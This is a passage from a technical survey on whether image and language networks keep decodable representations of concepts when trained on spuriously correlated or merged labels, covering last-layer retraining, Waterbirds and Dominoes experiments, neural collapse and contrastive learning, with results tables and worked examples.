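A linear probe could decode XOR reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using XOR. To check whether XOR was present in a nonlinear form, Hermann and Lampinen also trained decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples, but these did only slightly better. A probe could still recover a single input entry with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature computed from that entry was useless for the task. That accuracy is too low to reconstruct XOR well. If a decoder recovers each of the two entries with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent,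 it gets their XOR right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The small training set probably made the loss of the concept worse. The easy feature matches the label in 80% of the 256 examples, so only about 51 contradict it, and about 46 of those follow XOR. A network can memorise that many examples instead of learning XOR. Qiu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step and found that a network eventually learned a hard parity function despite a shortcut.

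Hermann and Lampinen also found that comparing whole networks is a poor substitute for probing. They measured how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs by correlating the distances between activation patterns. By this measure, a network trained to report both features was very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. The easy feature dominated the comparison, even though the first network had also learned the hard one.

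### Waterbirds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues disputed how far such results apply to realistic data. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and another network on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against grey.

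| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply on ordinary backgrounds as the correlation rose, but it hardly changed on grey backgrounds, even for the network trained without any birds on the wrong background. That network's output layer is linear and still classifies about 94% of the birds on grey correctly, so its final activations must separate the two bird types well when the background provides no competing cue.

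Low worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean that a network learned a background shortcut. The network trained only on grey backgrounds had no such shortcut to learn, yet its worst-group accuracy fell to 75.2% on real backgrounds, close to the 73.8% of the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar background clutter can apparently lower accuracy about as much as a learned shortcut does.

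Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the roles, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, but it rose to 92.7% on backgrounds without birds, so the network had relied too heavily on the bird. The background is therefore not simply the easier feature in Waterbirds, and the benchmark lacks the large gap in difficulty that Hermann and Lampinen built into their artificial task.

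Removing the background limits what the test can show, because it changes the input. A detector that works on a grey background might fail when the same activations must also represent a forest. Blanking out part of a picture can also leave a cue behind. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in images pairing a handwritten 0 or 1 with a second object, a network may classify an empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A better test is to leave the images unchanged and replace only the output layer.

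### Last-layer retraining as a probe

Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting, and most later work calls it last-layer retraining. It has four steps.

1. Train the network on the biased data in the usual way.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze everything below it.
3. Take a smaller set of images in which all groups are the same size, and record the network's final activations for each image.
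4. Fit a new linear output layer to these activations by logistic regression, and measure its worst-group accuracy on test images.

The label in Waterbirds is the bird type, so the new output layer, fitted to group-balanced images, is a linear probe for the essential concept. A high score means that the concept was separable and the old output layer underused it. A low score could mean that the concept is absent, present in a nonlinear form, or heavily entangled with the shortcut.

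Because the balanced set is usually small compared with the number of activations, Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of the new weights to zero. They also fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

They applied the method to four benchmarks, including CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person is blond and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1% of the training data. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

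| Dataset | Worst group, original output layer | Worst group, retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training the whole network to minimise its loss on the worst group, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Retraining one layer nearly matched or beat it on three of the datasets and scored three points lower on MultiNLI.

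On Waterbirds, the information about birds must have come from the frozen layers, because the network could not learn it well from the balanced images alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues used those images to retrain all the layers from scratch, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

The method also worked when the data that trained those layers contained no examples from the minority groups. Retraining the output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

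Retraining the output layer helped much less on ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in only 21.4% of such test images. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its output layer on ImageNet pictures with the original textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on those altered pictures reached 81.4%. The standard network's output layer did not use all the shape information available to it, but classifying mainly by shape required changing the lower layers too.

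### Dominoes and coloured digits

All the benchmark networks above started from pretrained weights, which may have supplied the concept before the biased training began. The Dominoes images provide a test without this advantage. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to classify and serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, and a photograph of a car or a truck. In 2020, Shah and colleagues used images of this kind to show that a network can rely on the simple half alone, but they examined only its predictions.

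Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each version, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They then fitted a new output layer, the probe, on group-balanced images. At 95% and 99%, the probe recovered the class of the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone. At 100%, the original networks had zero accuracy in the worst group. The probe still did well on the 7s and 9s and the clothing, but poorly on cars and trucks.

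A control experiment makes the results at 100% easier to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only, so the networks never saw the second object, and then fitted a new output layer to predict the bottom half.

| Bottom half | Probe accuracy after training on top halves only | Probe accuracy after training on both halves at 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
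| Coat or dress | 92.1% | comparable to the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | comparable to the control |

Only the 7s and 9s provide clear evidence of learning under full correlation. The probe could tell coats from dresses, but so could the control, a probe on a network that had never trained on clothing. General-purpose detectors for edges and strokes are apparently enough for that distinction. They are not enough to tell cars from trucks, and the network developed little else at 100% correlation, so the concept was close to lost in that version. At 99% correlation, the probe beat the control in all three versions.

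High decodability can therefore mean that a network learned the concept despite the bias, or that the concept was easy to decode from activations the network developed for something else. The difference hardly matters for repairing the output layer, but it does for predicting what will happen with a harder concept.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST to test correlations between colour and class that ranged from moderate to full. They grouped the ten digits into five classes, gave each class a usual colour, and trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

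| Training images with the class's usual colour | Worst group, original output layer | Worst group, retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, nearly all of the failure was in the output layer. At 100%, a new output layer recovered 77.3 of the 94.5 points lost, and the remaining 17 points suggest that the activations themselves had become worse. The same network can thus lose part of a concept and ignore part of what remains. Some of the 77.3 points may come from what an untrained network would already encode about digits.

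### How much pretraining contributes

On Waterbirds, pretraining mattered more than anything in the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 that started from random weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with the original output layer and 53.9% with a retrained one, compared with 92.9% for the pretrained network. Random guessing would score 50%, so the retrained layer could extract very little about the bird. On CelebA, the network trained from scratch reached 85.0% after retraining, only about three points below the pretrained one.

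Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images are too few to learn a good detector from scratch. If so, the failure has more to do with scarce data than with the shortcut. One could check this by training a network from scratch on equally few images with balanced backgrounds and seeing whether a probe does better.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare many more networks. They first tested whether methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better activations. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After they retrained both output layers on balanced data, it was 90% with group DRO and 91.1% with ordinary training. Group DRO's original advantage had come mostly from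 better output-layer weights. Across six datasets, none of the specialised methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining.

The choice of architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 combinations of the two on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of a satellite image dataset and a chest X-ray dataset. On every dataset except the X-rays, the decodability of the concept rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy on ordinary test data. Weight decay had little consistent effect on decodability. Stopping training early often improved a network's predictions but seldom improved how well a probe could recover the concept, so later training seems to make the network rely more on the shortcut without erasing the concept.

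Izmailov and colleagues also fitted output layers to pretrained networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, and training it on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. The bigger version's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. They conclude that Waterbirds should not serve as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

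A pretrained network's high score on Waterbirds shows that biased training did not destroy its bird detector, but it is only weak evidence about whether such training could build one. The satellite images are a harder test because they look unlike anything in ImageNet. Training on them made the essential concept easier to decode, although networks that started from random weights still did poorly.

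The results on chest X-rays are more ambiguous. The label is whether a lung has collapsed, and the shortcut is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Retraining the output layer often brought no improvement, which Izmailov and colleagues take as a sign that the original layer already weighted the features well. A network whose activations encoded the collapse poorly would give the same result, since a new output layer cannot use information that the activations lack.

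### When training makes pretrained features worse

In Waterbirds and Dominoes, the essential concept agrees with almost every label. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) asked what happens when more labels contradict it, for instance because annotators made mistakes. They compared two noise rates in the training data, the share of labels that contradict the essential concept and the share that contradict the shortcut. They take these to be 0% and 5% in ordinary Waterbirds.

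Their theory uses a linear network with one hidden layer that predicts a number *y*. The essential concept *x*₁ determines *y* up to some noise with variance *σ*_c², and in the training data the shortcut *x*₂ equals *y* plus noise with variance *σ*_s². The best prediction from both is *αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂, where

*α* = *σ*_s² / (*σ*_c² + *σ*_s²).

The noisier source gets less weight. At test time the shortcut carries no information about *y*, and *x*₂ consists only of its noise.

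Suppose the network has a single hidden unit, *x*₁ has a variance of 1, *σ*_c² = 0.1 and *σ*_s² = 0.4. Then *α* = 0.8, and the hidden unit learns 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂, up to a scale factor. At test time, the concept contributes 0.64 to the unit's variance and the shortcut's noise contributes 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016, so 98% of the variance comes from the concept. If the two noise levels are swapped, the unit learns 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. The concept then contributes 0.04 and the noise 0.064, so the concept's share is only 38%. Retraining the output layer can only rescale the unit, which leaves this mixture unchanged.

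For wider hidden layers, Ye and colleagues prove that if the concept is less noisy than the shortcut, the test error after retraining approaches at most 1 + *σ*_c²/*σ*_s² times the best possible error. If the concept is noisier, the error can stay far above that minimum. The proofs assume unlimited data, infinitely small training steps and a hidden layer much narrower than the input. The network is also linear, so neither feature is harder to compute than the other.

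They tested the prediction on pretrained networks by changing some labels. At each noise level, they fitted one new output layer to the original pretrained network and another to the same network after training on the biased data. On a version of Dominoes with photographs as the concept and digits as the shortcut, this training improved accuracy by 6.7% where the concept was less noisy than the shortcut. As the concept became noisier or the shortcut more reliable, training instead reduced accuracy, by up to 12%. On Waterbirds, training became harmful when 6% of the labels were wrong, just above the 5% of images in which the background misleads.

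The CelebA results fit the theory less well. Ye and colleagues adjusted the data so that gender disagreed with hair colour in 6% of cases. The benefit of training shrank from 2.5% to 0.5% as the share of wrong labels rose to 10%, but it remained positive. Comparing noise levels predicts the direction of the change better than it predicts the exact point where training becomes harmful.

A proposed remedy, *freeze then train*, protects part of the pretrained representation. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the pretrained network's activations on the training images vary most. It freezes some of these directions, by default enough to make up a quarter of the final features, and trains the remaining features on the labels as usual. It then refits the output layer on data without the spurious correlation. Because the frozen directions do not depend on the labels,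 wrong labels cannot remove a concept from them.

| Wrong labels in Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Freeze then train | Frozen pretrained features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies after retraining the output layer. They are not directly comparable with the earlier Waterbirds figures because Ye and colleagues grouped the images by background alone. As the last column shows, using only the frozen pretrained features worked at least as well on this dataset as freeze then train when 6% or more of the labels were wrong. Freeze then train preserves a concept that the pretrained network already represents, but has no special means of creating one that the network lacks.

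### Why retraining the last layer works

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even if the images used for retraining were as unbalanced as the original training data. If so, something in the two-stage procedure itself must help. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two explanations for the improvement.

The evidence went against the first explanation, which involved *neural collapse*, a state in which the activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Under this explanation, the majority groups would dominate that point and bias the output layer. The activations of fresh images would not have collapsed, so a new output layer fitted to them might find a boundary with a wide margin on both sides and treat the groups more fairly. On four benchmarks, however, the training activations did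 not collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new output layer also remained far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

The second explanation was that retraining succeeded simply because it used better-balanced data. Hill and colleagues varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, independently in the data used to train the network and the data used to retrain its output layer. Retraining helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the scores after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with those of whole networks trained at the same balance.

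Methods that appeared to work without balanced data in fact introduced balance indirectly. One gives more weight to images that the original network misclassifies, which tend to belong to the minority groups. The earlier method succeeded on Waterbirds because its retraining images came from the validation set, where the groups are better balanced than in the training data.

Within the range tested, these results support the view that the concept is present but ignored. If the original bias had seriously damaged the activations, balancing only the output layer's training data could not have brought the network so close to one trained on balanced data throughout. But all the networks were pretrained, and the minority groups were never smaller than 5% of the majority groups' size, so the experiment did not test the conditions in which Dominoes networks lost a concept.

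### Conditions that reconcile the results

Kirichenko and colleagues expect the concept to remain decodable if the shortcut is not perfectly correlated with the label, or if the concept is not much harder to learn than the shortcut. In the other experiments, pretraining and label noise also affect whether the concept remains decodable. In each row below, one condition changes while the dataset or the training procedure stays the same.

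| Condition | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (digits with cars and trucks) | 99%: close to the best possible accuracy | 100%: about as decodable as in a network that never saw the vehicles |
| Gap in difficulty (Dominoes at 100% correlation) | 7s and 9s: 99% | Cars and trucks: comparable to 61.4% |
| Pretraining (Waterbirds, after retraining) | Pretrained: 92.9% | From scratch: 53.9% |
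| Label noise (Waterbirds, change due to training) | No wrong labels: gain of 1.8 points | 10% wrong labels: loss of 5.5 points |

Whether the network learns the essential concept depends on both the strength of the correlation and the difficulty of the concept. At 100% correlation, no training example rewards the network for preferring the essential concept to the shortcut, so the outcome depends on how much of the concept it learns before the shortcut has reduced the loss. The network can learn enough of an easy concept in that time, but not of a hard one. Even 1% of exceptions to the correlation was enough for the network to learn about cars and trucks, given 500 passes through the data.

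A pretrained network may already have a detector for the concept, so the question becomes whether biased training will destroy it rather than whether it can build one. In the previous section's two-feature example, a concept that started with large weights likewise remained easy to decode. But Ye and colleagues' experiments show that pretraining gives only limited protection, because labels that often contradict the concept can make a pretrained network worse.

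Hermann and Lampinen's XOR task does not fit either simple rule. The network lost the hard feature even though the easy feature matched only 80% of the labels and the hard feature was less noisy, which is the favourable case in Ye and colleagues' theory. The network had no pretraining and few examples, and the two features differed greatly in difficulty, which a theory of linear networks leaves out. A correlation below 100% between the easy feature and the labels therefore does not guarantee that a concept survives, particularly when a network must learn a difficult concept from scratch on a small dataset.

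## Concepts that the training labels merge

Labels that merge groups leave out the concept that distinguishes them, as "waterbird" leaves out the difference between albatrosses and mallards. This differs from the problem of shortcuts, which compete with a concept that the labels do depend on.

With the cross-entropy loss, it is possible to calculate exactly what merging removes. Suppose a network with separate labels gives a photograph of an albatross a probability of 0.5 for albatross, 0.3 for mallard and 0.2 for landbird. Its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If the two waterbirds share a label, the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223. The missing 0.470 equals −log(0.5/0.8), which is the loss for choosing between the two waterbirds. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) gives the general form,

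L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class.

Training on merged labels minimises only L_coarse, which has the same value whether or not the network can distinguish the birds within a class.

A network may still learn the distinction as a step in predicting the merged label. In the theory of *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), when each subclass has its own label, a feature specific to the subclass is about as frequent among the images with that label as a feature common to the whole class, so the hidden units that detect the two features grow at about the same rate. Under a merged label, the specific feature is rarer than the common one, so its detectors tend to grow more slowly.

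### Neural collapse

Late in training, neural collapse may also erase distinctions that a network learned earlier. In neural collapse, the activations for each class converge towards a single point. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) first described it in networks that continue to train after they classify every training example correctly. The class means also spread out at equal distances and angles, the output weights line up with them, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

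The usual measure of the shrinkage compares two covariance matrices. Σ_W describes how activations vary around their own class mean, averaged over the *C* classes. Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The measure is

NC1 = (1/*C*) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions in which the class means differ. NC1 is therefore the variance within classes relative to the variance between them, and it approaches zero as the classes collapse.

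If collapse were exact, every waterbird in the training set would have the same activations. A probe would then give albatrosses and mallards the same score, whatever its weights. Every concept that varies only within a class would be absent from the layer.

However, NC1 can be zero without exact collapse. The means of *C* classes differ in at most *C* − 1 directions, and the formula ignores variation in all other directions. For a ResNet-18 with five classes, NC1 measures variation in only four directions of a 512-dimensional activation space, so the activations for albatrosses and mallards could be far apart in the other 508 without raising NC1.

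Most proofs that collapse is optimal treat each activation vector as a free variable. The arrangement that minimizes the loss then depends only on the labels, and it puts all examples of a class at a single point. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) object in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that these proofs leave out the inputs. To collapse, a real network has to map different images to the same point, and it may never do so exactly.

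### How a cluster can shrink and stay separable

How well a probe can separate two subclasses depends on the gap between their means relative to the noise around each. Suppose a unit averages 11 for albatrosses and 9 for mallards, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Two kinds of landbird average −9 and −11 with the same noise. The variance within each class is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and the variance between classes is 10² = 100, so NC1 is ½ × 1.25/100 = 0.006. The separation *s* between albatrosses and mallards is 2/0.5 = 4.

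| Change from the start | Albatross and mallard means | Noise | NC1 | Separation *s* | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Gap and noise both shrink tenfold | 10.1 and 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.00006 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Gap shrinks a hundredfold, noise tenfold | 10.01 and 9.99 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the cluster is so small compared with the distance of 20 between the classes that it looks like a single point, but a probe separates the two birds as well as before. The probe's weights must be ten times larger, so a probe with a penalty on large weights may miss the concept unless the analyst first rescales the activations. In the third row, the concept is nearly lost. NC1 is tiny in both rows, so the analyst cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

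### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test which case occurs in practice. They merged the classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it converged, and NC1 fell, as expected under neural collapse.

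Next, they measured the average squared distance between the final activations of each pair of original classes. Airplanes and dogs moved close together, but airplanes stayed closer to other airplanes than to dogs. The grouping by original class appeared early in training. The grouping by merged label came later, but the original classes were still distinguishable after 1,000 passes through the data.

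To find out how much of the original classification had survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover it without the original labels.

1. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Within each merged class, they split the points into two clusters.
3. They trained a linear probe on the full activations to predict which of the ten clusters each training image belonged to.
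4. They matched the clusters to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy on the test images.

The probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The matching in the last step cannot explain this accuracy, because there are only two ways to match the clusters in each pair. The ease of separating points in a high-dimensional space does not explain it either, because the probe was not fitted on the test images.

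The pairs, however, made separate representations unusually likely. Airplanes and dogs have so little in common that a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without first detecting each separately. Albatrosses and mallards, by contrast, share webbed feet and other features, any of which might be enough to recognise a "waterbird", so a network trained on that label might not learn to distinguish them.

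Yang and colleagues found signs of this difference in CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form twenty natural groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on these groups separated some of the classes within them but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When trained on twenty random groups instead, it separated the classes within each group much better. This evidence is weaker than the CIFAR-10 result because it comes from t-SNE plots, which can hide a separation that a linear probe would find. On CIFAR-10, ResNet and DenseNet separated the merged classes but VGG, an older design, did not, and some learning rates and weight decay settings preserved the separation better than others.

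### A theorem about merged clusters

Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network can separate clusters that share a label. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters with perpendicular means of equal length. Two clusters are labeled +1 and two are labeled −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the plain sum of the hidden units. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the hidden layer. After a set number of steps, with high probability, two training examples from the same cluster have much closer hidden activations than two from different clusters with the same label.

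This happens because the hidden units align more strongly with the cluster means than with the noise in individual examples. Two clusters with perpendicular means therefore activate the units in different patterns, even though training pushes both towards the same output.

The proof requires far more input dimensions than examples. One setting that satisfies its conditions has a million dimensions but only about 80 examples and 14 hidden units. The proof also uses a loss that approximates the logistic loss only while the outputs are small, so it describes an early stage of training. It cannot establish that the clusters remain separate in the late stage, when collapse occurs. Finally, the proof assumes that the cluster means are perpendicular, which makes the merged clusters as dissimilar as airplanes and dogs.

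### Contrastive learning with labels

Cross-entropy is indifferent to distinctions within a class, but some other losses penalise them. *Contrastive learning* trains a network by comparing examples with one another. In SimCLR, a widely used version that *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) takes as its baseline, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. The network maps each view to a vector, its *embedding*. For a positive pair with embeddings *u* and *v*, both of length 1, the loss is

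−log [exp(*u·v*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*u·w*/*τ*)],

where the sum runs over the embeddings *w* in the comparison and *τ*, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training brings positive pairs together and moves negative pairs apart. Researchers then usually fit a linear probe to the frozen network to perform a task.

Contrastive learning does not require labels, but *supervised* contrastive learning uses them to treat any two images of the same class as a positive pair. If an albatross and a mallard have the same label, the loss pulls their representations together. *Class collapse* occurs when all the examples of a class end up at the same point.

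Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, asked whether class collapse extends to new images. In their model, each input is a sum of perpendicular features and noise. One feature gives the class (such as dog or cat), another gives the subclass (such as fluffy or not), and others are irrelevant (such as the background). The network is linear and is trained with a simplified contrastive loss that makes proofs easier.

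Every solution with the lowest possible supervised loss provably maps all the training images of a class to one point, but these solutions can differ on new images. Some respond to fluffiness and cancel that response on each training image by also responding to the image's noise. A new image has different noise, so the cancellation fails, and a linear probe can recover fluffiness almost perfectly. The cancellation requires large weights, so the solution with the smallest weights does not respond to fluffiness, and no linear probe on its embeddings can detect fluffiness better than chance.

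The solution that training reaches depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that this *simplicity bias* is why collapse occurs. They prove only that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training. In their simulations, the network later unlearned the feature.

Xue and colleagues found a similar result with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the twenty group labels. They used a linear probe to predict the hundred classes of the test images. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, ending at 26.1%, while accuracy on the twenty groups did not drop. A classifier that always identified the group correctly and guessed among its five classes would score 20%, so little of the distinction between classes within a group was left.

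Adding the unsupervised loss, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for the supervised loss, raised the figure to 41.4%. The unsupervised loss treats every image as different from every other, which counteracts the pull towards a single point. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) had already spread out each class in *Perfectly Balanced* by adding a contrastive loss within the class and an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. On five datasets, their method improved transfer from coarse to fine labels by 11.1 points.

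In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) calculated how much unsupervised loss is needed to prevent collapse. With ten large classes of equal size, its share of the total loss must exceed 0.80 at a temperature of *τ* = 0.9, 0.55 at *τ* = 0.5, and only about 0.00015 at *τ* = 0.1, a common setting. Below the threshold, the embeddings that minimize the loss are identical for all examples in a class.

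A network that avoids collapse can still fail to preserve a subclass. In the optimum that Lee and colleagues derive, any two images of the same class are equally far apart, so an albatross is no closer to another albatross than to a mallard. Like the free-variable proofs of neural collapse, this calculation leaves out the content of the images. Whether the extra variance carries a useful concept depends on which images the network represents similarly.

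### Contrastive learning without labels

Training without the labels no longer pulls the representations of albatrosses and mallards together, but it creates another way to lose the distinction between them. If an easy feature is enough to match the two views of an image, training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder one. This is *feature suppression*, the contrastive counterpart of gradient starvation.

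*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes an experiment that added a different watermark to the corner of each CIFAR-10 image and kept it in both views of the image. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to nearly zero once the network had learned the watermarks, which left little training signal for learning about dogs or horses. According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that a few bits of an easy shared feature can prevent a network from learning competing features at all.

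Xue and colleagues prove that an embedding with too few dimensions can cause this. In their linear model, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most and drops the rest. Suppose the embedding has three dimensions, one of which is used for a constant offset. If fluffiness has a variance of 0.9, the background 0.8 and the difference between dogs and cats 0.64, the embedding encodes fluffiness and background but not whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Other solutions with the same loss do encode that difference, so simplicity bias again determines whether the network represents it.

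A wider network should therefore be better able to keep concepts separable. Xue and colleagues added random bits to CIFAR images as an easy, irrelevant feature and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths without labels. They then fitted linear probes for the original classes and for broader groups of those classes.

| Network width | CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-10 groups | CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-100 groups |
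|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

Accuracy rose with width, and it rose most for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A wider network also has more capacity in its other layers, so the larger embedding may not be the only cause.

Xue and colleagues prove that suppression can occur in an embedding of any size if the easy feature identifies every image uniquely and the alterations leave it intact while disturbing the useful features. The remedy in that case is to alter the easy feature, for example by changing colours at random when the background colour would identify the image.

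Labels can also help against feature suppression. On the CIFAR-100 images with random bits, the combined loss reached 35.7% on the classes and 63.9% on the groups. The supervised loss alone reached 28.1% and 61.1%, and the unsupervised loss alone reached 34.1% and 52.3%.

### Larger and longer-trained networks

Training for longer gives clusters more time to collapse. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that the training loss and the variance within classes settle on different time scales, so a flat loss curve does not mean the clusters have stopped shrinking. But ordinary classifiers often stay far from collapse on realistic data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites ratios of within-class to between-class variance ranging from about 0.0001 on handwritten digits to more than 1 on a subset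 of ImageNet. In the last-layer retraining experiments by Hill and colleagues, NC1 on the training data stayed within a factor of ten of its value on unseen data.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, explain that a network can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its activations, without moving them closer to their class means. They designed losses that prevent this, and networks trained with these losses reached at least 95% on measures of collapse. Transfer to other datasets improved by an average of 5.5% in relative terms. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse transfer. Both results can hold, because a transfer task suffers only if it depends on a distinction that the network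 has lost.

The most direct evidence about scale comes from *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025), which used contrastive learning to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. These names merge juveniles with adults of the same species, and males with females. As the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images, the network became better at distinguishing these groups, and the distance between them grew relative to the variation within each group.

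Gu and colleagues found that as the training data grew, differences of age and sex within a species increasingly lay in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. They argue that variation in such directions barely affects the loss once the species are well separated. This explains why the variation can persist through training, but not why it becomes clearer with more data. The network also started from CLIP, which had already been trained on general images and captions, and its further training included 26 million such pairs. Some of what it encoded about age and sex may therefore have come from captions rather than from photographs labelled by species.

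In language models, the evidence on scale covers only the shrinkage of variability within classes. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so all contexts that precede the same token share a label. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on simple stories and found that variability within these classes fell as the models grew and trained for longer. As in the numerical example, this variability can fall whether the model keeps or loses the distinctions between contexts.

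### When merging destroys a concept

Merging is most likely to destroy a concept if the network can predict the label without it and the loss penalises variation within a class. Supervised contrastive training on the natural groups of CIFAR-100 meets both conditions, and it left little information beyond the group labels. Ordinary training on unrelated pairs meets neither condition, and the signal shrank but remained easy to decode. These two experiments differ in both the labels and the loss, so they do not show how much each contributes. The mixed results for natural groups under ordinary training suggest that the labels matter even when the loss does not penalise variation within a class.

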